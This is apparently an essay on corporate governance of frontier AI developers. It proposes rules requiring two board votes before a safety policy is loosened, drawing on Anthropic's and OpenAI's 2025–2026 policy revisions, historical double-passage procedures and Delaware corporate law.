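Developers also form firm expectations about models they haven't built. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the safety document for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had stated that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner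 points out that both statements can be true. But a company that can put such a forecast in a securities filing has a fair idea of how a looser safety policy would affect it, even if the change waits for the next model generation.

The directors may be unsure how risky the next model will prove in tests, but they still know who will profit. The wait might ease some pressure inside the company, since a manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's launch gains nothing from a looser rule that starts with the next model. A chief executive who plans several models ahead has less reason to mind the wait.

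The November filing also suggests that a board should see forecasts as well as test results before a second vote. A board that looked only at the results for Mythos 5.2 would have learned that the model was below the threshold, but would not have seen the company's forecast.

### How long each version would have waited

The five policy versions of 2026 took effect at intervals of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. The table lists them and the two 2025 versions alongside Anthropic's main model releases. Opus was the company's most capable line until it announced Mythos in April 2026. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, with stronger safeguards so that anyone can use it.

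| Period | Policy versions | Main model releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to March 2025 | 2.1 (31 March) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February) |
| April to June 2025 | 2.2 (14 May) | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (22 May) |
| July to September 2025 | None | Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September) |
| October to December 2025 | None | Haiku 4.5 (15 October), Opus 4.5 (24 November) |
| January to March 2026 | 3.0 (24 February) | Opus 4.6 (5 February), Sonnet 4.6 (17 February) |
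| April to June 2026 | 3.1 (2 April), 3.2 (29 April), 3.3 (26 May) | Mythos Preview (7 April, restricted), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June) |
| July to September 2026 | 3.4 (8 July) | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September) |
| October to early December 2026 | None by mid-November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |

Under a second-vote rule, the wait would have depended on what counted as the next generation. The table below shows the number of days from the policy's effective date to the model's release under two definitions: the next release at the top of Anthropic's range, and the next whole-number version, such as Claude 5 after Claude 4.

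| Version | Next top model | Wait | Next whole number | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 | Opus 4 | 52 days | Claude 4 | 52 days |
| 2.2 | Opus 4 | 8 days | Claude 4 | 8 days |
| 3.0 | Mythos Preview | 42 days | Claude 5 | 105 days |
| 3.1 | Mythos Preview | 5 days | Claude 5 | 68 days |
| 3.2 | Mythos 5 | 41 days | Claude 5 | 41 days |
| 3.3 | Mythos 5 | 14 days | Claude 5 | 14 days |
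| 3.4 | Mythos 5.1 | 55 days | None by 5 December | At least 150 days |

With a wait of only five or eight days, the board would probably have voted twice on nearly the same evidence. Developers test models before releasing them, so most of the results for Mythos Preview probably existed when version 3.1 took effect. To prevent this, the rule could count only a model whose evaluation began after the first vote.

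Counting only whole-number model releases as new generations makes the waits longer, but their length depends on luck. The wait would have been two weeks for version 3.3 of the policy. For version 3.4, adopted 43 days later, the wait would not have ended by December.

Any loosenings in versions 3.0 to 3.3 would also have come up for confirmation together on 9 June. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite of the policy, and only 37 days after it took effect, version 3.1 reworded the threshold for automated AI research. Under Swedish rules, a reworded amendment has to start the process again. A developer would do better to confirm individual clauses than whole versions, so that correcting one clause didn't restart the wait for the others.

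Outsiders usually can't make the same calculation for the training-start rule, because developers rarely announce when training begins. In one recent exception, Anthropic said it would start training its next model in January 2027. If it began no other large run after 8 July 2026, the training-start rule would have delayed any loosening in version 3.4 by at least 177 days, and customers would have waited even longer for a model built under the looser policy.

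### What counts as a generation?

Anthropic's policy already uses the word "generation" without defining it. A footnote on measuring the pace of AI progress refers to a trend over "at least three model generations".

Version numbers are a poor guide to model generations because the company chooses them. Opus 5.5, which customers could use by the end of October 2026 according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, has a higher number than Fable 5.2 but is less capable. Release dates can mislead too. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, which a small group of organisations already had. If any Opus release counted as a generation, Opus 4.8 would have ended the wait for version 3.3 after two days, without testing anything near the limit of what Anthropic could build.

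It is also unclear whether point releases should count as new generations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the pair as an upgrade, with improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. An upgrade can come from a new run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, or from further training of an existing model. Even a small upgrade might reveal a new danger, but if every upgrade counted, a developer could produce a "generation" whenever it wanted a vote.

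Internal models raise the opposite problem. The August 2026 Risk Report assesses an unnamed "Model 2" alongside Mythos 5. Counting unreleased models would let a board confirm a loosening based on a model outsiders have never heard of, but excluding them would force the board to ignore what may be its best evidence until the company decides to release them.

A measurable trigger would leave less room for argument, and Anthropic once had one. Version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, or after six months of improvements made after pretraining. The current policy gives the example of computing power and efficiency each growing threefold in a year, a ninefold increase altogether. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and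 a half months (log 4/log 9 = 0.63 of a year). If the pace doubled, to 81-fold a year, the same increase would take less than four months.

Someone has to apply even a numerical trigger, and the company can change it. Before version 2.0, the time limit was three months. Anthropic missed it by three days and then lengthened it to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had favoured frequent testing over thorough testing. The current policy relies more on judgement. It requires a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. Version 3.3 revised the terms of that requirement.

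Under the present policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer would probably decide whether a new generation had arrived. The officer also helps to propose changes to the policy, so an outside evaluator would be better. The METR staff who work inside Anthropic could perhaps check when a training run began and how the new model compares with the old one, if their access covers those records.

### The training delay of November 2026

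Even if "next generation" were perfectly defined, the company would still decide when to build it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed a training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argued that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely.

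StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the statement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company would postpone the run further if necessary.

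The delay was a safety precaution, and nothing suggests that Anthropic made it with its amendment rules in mind. But it would have had opposite effects under the two generation rules. Suppose the board approves a loosening in mid-December. If training had begun in November as planned, a training-start rule would have kept the next model under the old policy. Because training begins in January instead, the looser policy would cover it.

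Under a second-vote rule, the delay would push the confirming vote back by at least six weeks. That would protect the old policy for longer, but it would also give a company that wants its loosening confirmed another reason not to postpone training. Amodei already described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Outsiders can't easily check such a delay either. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and moved to the next stage of its normal cycle. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover, someone would probably blow the whistle. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, had told Fortune (2026) in September, after earlier temporary slowdowns, that the industry needed "predictable,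 verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. A rule that depends on the date of the next model also requires predictable, verifiable pacing.

Anthropic has changed its release schedule for other reasons before. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. In November 2024, Willison (2024) quoted a Bloomberg report that Anthropic still planned to release Opus 3.5 but would not commit to a timetable. It never released a model of that name. A loosening adopted just after the release of Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and held until the next Opus, would have waited more than fourteen months. In June 2026, three days after Fable 5's public release (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), US restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw the model until July.

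Generations may also get shorter. Claude 5 arrived 383 days after Claude 4, but Mythos 5.1 followed Mythos 5 after 84 days, and Mythos 5.2 came 69 days after that. If AI systems speed up AI research, a one-generation wait will shrink just as mistakes become harder to reverse. A fixed number of days avoids this problem but can be too short. Amodei also promised in his essay that for 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called this wholly inadequate and, for illustration, imagined six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself. Waiting 14 days after each would total 84 days.

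### Adding a generation to a change of deciders

Waiting for a new generation makes the most sense when the loosening rests on a prediction about that generation. Suppose a developer wants to stop filtering certain chemistry questions because it expects its models to refuse the dangerous ones without a filter. At the first vote, it could publish a forecast that, with the filter off, the next model will refuse at least 99% of the dangerous requests in a test that an outside reviewer has designed. A 90-day wait wouldn't test that forecast, and newly elected directors could only guess whether it was right. Once the reviewer had tested the model, trustees with no shares in the company could hold the confirming vote. They would have no financial reason to excuse a failed forecast, and they wouldn't need to be AI researchers to recognize one.

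Fixed time limits would weaken the company's control over the vote's timing. For instance, the rules could bar the confirming vote until six months after the first vote, and end the loosening if no qualifying model had appeared within eighteen months. A developer whose next model was ready after four months could not bring the vote forward by hurrying, and could delay training by six weeks for safety reasons without postponing the vote.

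A long enough gap between models can also change who makes the decision. The 383 days between Claude 4 and Claude 5 were long enough to include an annual shareholder meeting and the end of every trustee's one-year term. The gaps of 69 and 84 days between later models were too short, so a developer that wanted both new evidence and new decision-makers would have to require each separately.

Some forecasts can be tested without a new model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system the company built to search for ways around its biological-weapons filters. Anthropic compared the system with the bug bounties it ran between April and September 2026, in which it paid outsiders to look for such weaknesses. The goal was for the system to match or beat the outsiders, and Anthropic declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early. If the company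 had wanted to cut back its bug bounties, its board could have waited for that comparison, and for an outside check of it, without waiting for a new Claude model.

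## Precedents and legal limits for making a company decide twice

A developer needs a rule that requires the second vote, whatever event it puts between the two votes. Companies, cooperatives and churches have followed such rules, some for generations. An American company that writes one for itself faces a legal difficulty, because Delaware law gives each new board full power to run the business, including the power to drop earlier boards' rules.

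### Organisations that vote twice

For over seventy years, British companies had to vote twice on their most important decisions. Under the *Joint Stock Companies Act 1856*, a "special resolution" needed approval from three quarters of the shareholders present at one meeting and a simple majority at another, one to three months later. Section 51 of the *Companies Act, 1862* shortened the gap to between 14 days and one month. Companies needed a special resolution to change their articles, the internal rules roughly equivalent to an American company's bylaws. Parliament later applied the same procedure to cooperatives in the *Industrial and Provident Societies Act, 1893*, and Hong Kong copied it in its company ordinance, *Companies* (1911).

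The confirming vote was easier to win than the first. If 100 shareholders voted at the first meeting, a resolution needed 75 votes. If the same 100 voted at the second, 51 were enough, so a resolution that had passed with exactly 75 could fail only if at least a third of its supporters changed their minds. If only 20 came back, 11 could confirm it.

Parliament abolished the second meeting in the reforms of 1928 and 1929. *Secretarial practice*, a handbook for company secretaries, traces those reforms to a committee under the barrister Wilfrid Greene, and explains that most of the 1928 Act did not take effect until the next year, when Parliament combined all the company legislation in a single Act. From then on, a special resolution needed a three-quarters majority at one meeting, with at least 21 days' notice.

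The second meeting was probably abolished because it seldom changed anything. The same shareholders met again within a month, usually with the same directors advising them. In its *Report* (1926), the Company Law Amendment Committee counted 90,918 companies with share capital in England and Scotland and said it believed the great majority were honestly run. It objected on principle to restrictions that would seriously hamper honest people in order to defeat an occasional wrongdoer, and a compulsory second meeting could easily look like such a restriction. The longer notice period kept some of the time for thought but placed it before the only vote.

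Swedish housing cooperatives, whose members live in the flats the cooperative owns, still vote twice. They can change their statutes either with the consent of every voting member or by decisions at two successive meetings, according to *Stadgeändring i bostadsrättsföreningar* (2022), a fact sheet from Riksbyggen, a company that serves many of them. The cooperative Strandbyn tells its members that full attendance is rare, so two meetings are the practical route. A simple majority is normally enough at the first meeting, but the second requires two thirds. A change that won 51 of 100 votes at the first meeting would need 67 at the second if 100 votes were cast again. This is the reverse of the British order, and it puts a much heavier burden on the people who want the change.

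Cooperatives have a lot of freedom to set the gap between the two votes. Under the statutes in Källsprånget 1's *Proposition nya stadgar* (2025), the board cannot call the second meeting until the first is over. The notice must report what the first meeting decided and go out at least two weeks ahead, so the shortest gap is two weeks. An association described in HSB's *Bilaga till punkt 23. Ändring av stadgarna* voted on 18 May 2017 and left the second vote to its 2018 annual meeting. A year gives members time to see how a proposal would work, but the voters are the same residents, apart from anyone who has moved.

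The Episcopal Church, the main Anglican church in the United States, requires two successive General Conventions to approve a constitutional amendment, and some of the voters change in between. The General Convention consists of a House of Bishops and a House of Deputies and normally meets at least every three years. Under Article XII of The Episcopal Church's *Constitution and Canons*, after one Convention takes up an amendment, the church sends it to every diocese (a regional unit under a bishop), which must hear of it at its own next convention. The next General Convention can adopt it by a majority of the bishops entitled to vote, leaving out retired bishops who are absent, and by separate majorities of the dioceses' clergy and lay delegations. According to Episcopal Archives' *Constitution and Canons*, both Conventions must approve identical language, while ordinary church laws need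 the approval of only one. Paulsen (2024), in *81st General Convention adopts constitutional change defining Book of Common Prayer*, reported that the church used this procedure to redefine its Book of Common Prayer, approving the new definition in 2022 and confirming it in June 2024.

| | British companies, 1862 to 1929 | Swedish housing cooperatives | The Episcopal Church |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
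| Gap between the votes | 14 days to one month | From about two weeks to a year | Usually two or three years |
| Which vote is harder to win? | The first | The second | The second |
| Who votes the second time? | The same shareholders | The same members | Newly chosen deputies and mostly the same bishops |

Of the three, the church's procedure is closest to the Riksdag's. Each diocese decides how to choose its deputies and can choose them after hearing of the proposal, though it may send the same people again. Bishops keep their seats because of their office and need not retire until 72. But both houses must agree, so the new deputies can stop an amendment even if every bishop still supports it. A safety committee that required a separate majority of its new members would work the same way.

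### Can a Delaware board bind the next one?

Parliament required British companies to hold the two meetings, and the Episcopal Church wrote its rule into its constitution. An AI developer's board would more likely adopt a two-vote rule by its own resolution, and a later board could then repeal it by another resolution.

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, the board runs the company except where the statute or the company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. A board can choose to vote twice, but it has little room to make its successors do so, as two rulings from 1998 show. Both concerned poison pills that boards had adopted against hostile takeovers.

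Toll Brothers, a builder of luxury homes, adopted a poison pill in June 1997. If anyone acquired 15% of the company, every other shareholder could buy new shares at half price. Directors can usually cancel a pill to let a bid through, but here only "continuing directors" could, meaning those in office before the company adopted the pill and any successors whom a majority of them had recommended or approved. If shareholders elected an entirely new board without the continuing directors' approval, it could not cancel the pill, which lasted until 2007.

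A shareholder sued, and in July 1998 Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the case, *Carmody v. Toll Brothers, Inc.* (reproduced on FindLaw). At that stage the court was deciding only whether the claims were legally sound, and it gave three statutory reasons why they were. If some directors have powers that others lack, the charter must provide for it. Stockholders have the right to elect such directors, so the existing board can't pick them. And the pill would deprive a future board of part of its power to manage the company.

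Toll Brothers replied that its continuing directors were simply a special committee, which a board may create without changing the charter. The court answered that a board can abolish a committee it created at any time, and so can any later board. Likewise, if an AI developer's board sets up a safety committee by resolution and gives it the confirming vote, the next board can abolish the committee before that vote.

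The second ruling dealt with a much shorter restriction. On 12 August 1998 Mentor Graphics, a maker of chip-design tools, offered $12.125 a share for its rival Quickturn, about 50% above the market price. Mentor also planned to replace Quickturn's directors at a special shareholder meeting. Nine days later, Quickturn's board changed the bylaws so that a meeting called by shareholders could take place only 90 to 100 days after the board confirmed the request was valid. It also changed its pill so that, if shareholders replaced a majority of the board, the new directors would have to wait 180 days before they could cancel it to help a bidder who had backed their election. Together, the measures would have delayed Mentor by at least nine months.

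Quickturn defended the 180-day provision as giving new directors time to learn what the company was worth before they sold it. That closely resembles the argument for a cooling-off period, and seven of the eight directors on the board that made it were outside directors. The Delaware Supreme Court still struck the provision down on 31 December in *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro* (reproduced by FindLaw). The court held that any limit on the board's authority must be in the charter, and Quickturn's charter contained none, so a newly elected board had full power from its first day. The bylaw, which delayed an election but did not limit the elected directors' powers, survived because the lower court had found it reasonable and Mentor did not appeal on that point.

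A developer could try to distinguish its case from Quickturn, but a board that wanted its two-vote rule to last would be wiser to put the rule in the charter. The court stressed that Quickturn's provision restricted the board on the sale of the company, a matter of fundamental importance to shareholders. A 90-day wait before weakening one safeguard restricts a new board less, and it would apply equally to the old one. But the rules on releasing AI models are also important to a company whose whole business is those models.

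### When only the old directors may decide

A continuing-director provision, which would let only the present directors and successors they approve loosen the safety policy, does the opposite of an intervening election. In Sweden, members who lose their seats lose their say over a pending amendment, and their replacements decide. Under Toll Brothers' pill, the replacements would have had no say, and the old directors would have kept theirs for as long as any of them remained on the board. Such a provision may still appeal to people who want a safety policy to last and believe the present board takes safety seriously.

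Suppose Anthropic had seven directors and adopted a rule of this kind. The Long-Term Benefit Trust later decides that its four directors have become too relaxed about risk and replaces them without asking for the old board's approval. Only the three continuing directors, all elected by stockholders, could then loosen the policy. The trust's appointees would hold a majority of the seats, but the trust would no longer have any influence over the decision that had prompted it to replace its directors.

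Under Quickturn's version, once a majority of the directors had changed, neither old nor new directors could cancel the pill for the bidder during the next 180 days. But the election itself triggered the restriction, so the new directors would have lost that power by winning.

Some substitutes for an election would also give directors unequal powers, such as a rule that new directors must separately approve a loosening or a rule that only the holders of certain seats may confirm it. Neither rule favours incumbents, but after *Carmody* both should be in the charter. Delaware law expressly lets a charter give directors elected by one class of stock more or fewer votes than other directors. Anthropic could use this to give the directors elected by the trust a separate vote on loosenings.

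### Contracts with stockholders

Since 2024, section 122(18) has given Delaware boards another way to bind their successors. In 2014, the investment bank Moelis signed an agreement with its founder and controlling stockholder that required the founder's approval for many board decisions. The Court of Chancery held in early 2024 that this violated section 141(a), but Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis, holding claims regarding stockholder agreement are time-barred* (2026) notes that the court recognised the same terms would have been valid in the charter. Many companies had similar agreements. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) calls the decision the catalyst for section 122(18), which Delaware's legislature passed within months.

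The new section of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a company promise, in a contract with current or prospective stockholders, not to take a specified action, or not to take it until certain people or bodies have agreed. The board decides what the stockholder must give in return, which can be very little. A court won't enforce a term that contradicts the charter or that would have been illegal in a charter. By July 2026 the legislature had not amended the section again.

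The courts have since become more lenient towards older agreements. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision because the stockholder had sued too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The court treated the disputed terms as "voidable" instead of "void", so they stand unless somebody challenges them in time. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* notes that the court did not decide whether the terms had violated section 141(a). The ruling left *Quickturn* in place, so a board still can't bind its successors just by passing a resolution.

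Because the trust holds Anthropic's Class T stock, the company could sign a contract with it promising that no loosening of the safety policy will take effect until the board has approved it twice, with a stated event in between. A charity could also buy a few shares and ask for the same promise, though the board would have to agree. The contract could probably also require an outside reviewer's approval, since the statutory section does not limit whose approval a contract may require.

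The company and the stockholder can cancel a contract like this whenever they both want to, so a promise to the founders' company would protect very little. If the company breaks the contract, the stockholder gets only the usual remedies for breach, and a trust with no financial stake would find it hard to prove it had lost money. The contract should therefore say that a court may order the company to comply. The board and stockholders might also be able to defeat the contract by amending the charter to contradict it.

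### Where to put the rule

| Location | Who can repeal the rule? | Who can enforce it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety policy | The board, in one vote | In practice, nobody outside the company |
| Bylaws | Stockholders, and usually the board as well | Stockholders |
| Charter | The board and stockholders, who must both agree | Stockholders, and possibly Delaware's attorney general |
| Contract with a stockholder | The company and that stockholder, who must both agree | That stockholder |
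| Settlement with a regulator | The company and the regulator, who must both agree | The regulator |

The rule is easiest to put in the safety policy, but it is also least secure there. A board that broke the rule would face criticism, and a consumer-protection agency might treat the broken public promise as deceptive. But nobody would have a clear right to make the board vote again.

Bylaws are only a little better. Under section 109 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can always change the bylaws, and the board can too if the charter allows it, as most charters do. A developer could write its charter so that the board could not change this bylaw. But at a controlled company the founders could still repeal it alone, and the *Quickturn* problem would remain, since section 141(a) provides for exceptions in the charter and does not mention bylaws. A bylaw that only sets a procedure has a better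 chance in court than one that takes a decision away from the board, and a court could treat a compulsory wait of several months as either.

Putting the limit in the charter avoids this problem. Section 102 allows a charter to contain almost any lawful provision that limits the powers of directors. A provision can also depend on outside events, including a decision by any person or body, if the charter clearly sets out how those events affect it. The charter could delay any loosening of the safety policy until after the next annual meeting, or until a named reviewer has reported and the board has voted again.

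Changing a charter already takes two approvals by different groups. Section 242 of the Delaware Code requires the board to pass a resolution in favour of the amendment, and then stockholders to approve it by a majority of all votes, not just those cast. At Anthropic, the trust's four directors could block the resolution if all of their seats were filled. The stockholder vote would be a weaker check, because the founders' 50.1% would probably be enough to approve the amendment. But a class of stock gets its own vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. If Anthropic wrote the two-vote rule as a right of Class T stock, the trust could veto the rule's repeal even if it had lost its board majority.

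Stockholders can sue in the Court of Chancery to enforce a charter. Now that Anthropic is listed, a worried customer or a safety charity could in principle buy one share and bring such a case. It would be fairly simple to prove that the board had skipped a required vote, but harder to prove that a change counted as a loosening, unless the charter also said who decides that. Section 124 also lets Delaware's attorney general ask a court to stop a company from carrying on unauthorized business, but it is uncertain whether releasing a model under an improperly amended policy would qualify.

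When a company agrees to a rule in a settlement with a regulator, as OpenAI did in its memorandum with California's attorney general, it can't drop the rule without the consent of a public official who doesn't own shares. Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, so a general election could replace an official whose consent the company needs. But regulators can seldom demand such terms. California could because OpenAI wanted approval for its restructuring. An attorney general also has many other cases and may agree to a change without much publicity. Legislation like the law governing investment funds' fundamental policies would be stronger, but a developer can't enact it.

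### Protecting the rule from repeal

Wherever the rule is written, repealing it has to count as a loosening. Suppose a developer's policy requires two votes, six months apart, for any loosening, and one vote for everything else. On Monday the board deletes the two-vote clause with a single vote, because it regards the deletion as procedural. On Tuesday it votes to drop a safeguard. Both votes followed the board's rules, but they were one day apart instead of six months.

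Article XII of the Episcopal Church's constitution prevents this without special wording, because it is part of the constitution and covers every amendment to it. British companies couldn't repeal their rule because it was in an Act of Parliament, but Parliament repealed it in the 1920s by passing an ordinary law.

Some American corporation laws give voting rules a similar protection automatically. Under *Greater quorum or voting requirements* in the North Carolina General Statutes, a provision that sets a required shareholder vote can't be changed by a smaller vote than it requires. Section 242 of Delaware's corporation law has a comparable rule. If a charter requires five of seven directors to approve a certain decision, four directors can't remove that requirement.

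However, Delaware's rule covers only requirements for "a greater number or proportion" of votes. It probably wouldn't protect a charter clause requiring two ordinary majorities six months apart, because neither vote would need a greater number. The charter would have to protect the clause expressly, for example by barring the board from proposing to amend it until the board has approved the same amendment twice, with an annual meeting in between. A court might not uphold this, because section 242 describes an amendment process with a single board resolution. A developer could reduce the risk by also requiring five votes out of seven both to loosen the policy and to repeal the clause, which would trigger the statutory protection.

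A double-passage rule is open to a fair objection if four of seven directors can adopt it in an afternoon but their successors need two votes and an annual meeting to repeal it. The D.C. Council's *Code of the District of Columbia* sensibly requires a board that changes its own voting requirements to meet either the requirement already in force or the proposed one, whichever is greater. By the same logic, a developer should adopt a double-passage rule by double passage. This would delay directors who want the rule by only a few months, and it would give stockholders and trustees time to object before the rule became hard to remove.

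The definition of a safety policy needs the same protection as the two-vote rule. The Episcopal Church can revise its prayer book only at two successive Conventions, but a single Convention can authorise additional services for use alongside it. A developer could similarly leave its safety policy untouched and issue a separate document that permits exceptions. If the charter applied the two-vote rule to any document that permits what the safety policy forbids, the board could not use a separate document to avoid the second vote.

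## Two past policy changes tested against each substitute

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a double-passage rule when it made its most debated revision to its safety policy, Anthropic in February 2026 and OpenAI in April 2025. Later appointments, reviews and model releases show who could have cast a confirming vote and what they would have known, but not how they would have voted, so everything here about a second vote is counterfactual. Outsiders know little even about the first votes, because neither company publishes how its directors or managers vote.

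### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the whole text. Anthropic had previously called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Version 2.1 had a section on restricting deployment and further scaling, which version 3.0 omits.

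The table is based on the new policy text and a comparison by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies what the new policy removed and kept.

| What happened | Terms of the policy |
| --- | --- |
| Dropped | The implied commitment to pause; required safeguards for models beyond the next capability level; nuclear and radiological weapons as a risk category; references to cyber operations |
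| Became a recommendation for the whole industry | Security that could stop a state from stealing a model's weights; a "strong argument", at each threshold, that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely |
| Kept | Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse; the Responsible Scaling Officer; the yearly check on procedure |
| Added | Risk Reports; the Frontier Safety Roadmap; a risk category for sabotage by AI systems; a promise to try to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar |

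Anthropic also removed a threshold for AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In version 3.0, Anthropic kept only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and no longer promised a written explanation.

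From October 2024, a footnote qualified the old commitment to pause by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals were careless. Under version 3.0, it starts with weaker safeguards for future models and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

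This matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. The old text would have required it to keep the strict safeguards until it could point to a careless rival. The new text lets it go ahead until it has strong evidence that all its serious rivals are careful, or clear evidence that none will soon catch up. In version 3.0, Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

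### The argument over the pause

Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't control the total risk. If it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* quotes Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's announcement added that tests were much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. The announcement also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to build.

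Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it. He argued that the old policy put pressure on risk assessment, because admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop work, with little benefit to the public. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure. He also argued that safety goals motivate staff best when they are ambitious but achievable. He thought the goal of making models hard to trick into helping with biological weapons had worked well, while the goal of keeping out state-backed hackers within a couple of years had mostly left people unsure what to do. He acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for giving outsiders the impression that it could not back out of its commitments.

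Williams and Freund began with a "rather negative" view of the change. They feared that without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They became more positive after studying it more closely. They had never thought Anthropic very likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models used only internally. But they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They thought it could easily have promised more, for example by requiring board approval to release any model above a certain capability level.

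Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, was more concerned about trust. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He also pointed out that Karnofsky had not worked at Anthropic when it made them. When rules are meant to last, the people who find a commitment burdensome are often not the people who made it. This doesn't weaken Karnofsky's arguments, but it shows why people who relied on the old text might want someone else to check them.

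Later events partly support both sides. In version 3.1, five weeks later, Anthropic said it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and by version 3.4 it said it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Nine months after the rewrite, it delayed its next model by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted stronger safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Losing the commitment did not stop Anthropic from slowing down, but the company chose the length of the delay itself, and nobody could have held it to a promise if it had chosen not to delay.

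### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The most discussed clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a system that has the capability but lacks comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

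OpenAI's reason, much like the one Anthropic gave ten months later, was that a careless release elsewhere would raise the risk to everyone and reduce what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Critics thought the change invited a race to the bottom, since each developer could justify weakening its rules by citing the last developer that had done so. The fourth condition limits this, but only if OpenAI judges its rival's safeguards correctly, and it may know little about them.

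The new version also stopped treating persuasion as a category of severe risk. The 2023 framework had required OpenAI to grade how well each model could change people's beliefs. OpenAI now reserved its main categories for dangers that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. It also moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of topics for further research. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that downgrading deception was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, noticed a loosening that the company had left out of its list of changes. OpenAI no longer promised to test fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular use) unless it planned to release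 their weights.

By September 2026, OpenAI had still not published the rewrite of the framework that its Astra model prompted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model was "Critical" in cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, which gives the clause on rivals a practical importance it lacked in 2025. If another developer released a similar model with much lighter monitoring, OpenAI could save computing power by reducing its own, and it would have a written procedure for doing so.

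### Who would have voted the second time?

According to the TIME report, Anthropic's board approved version 3.0 unanimously. Six directors appear to have been in office that day. One director joined in April and another resigned in May. From then until at least late October, the board consisted of five people who had voted for the change and one who hadn't voted on it.

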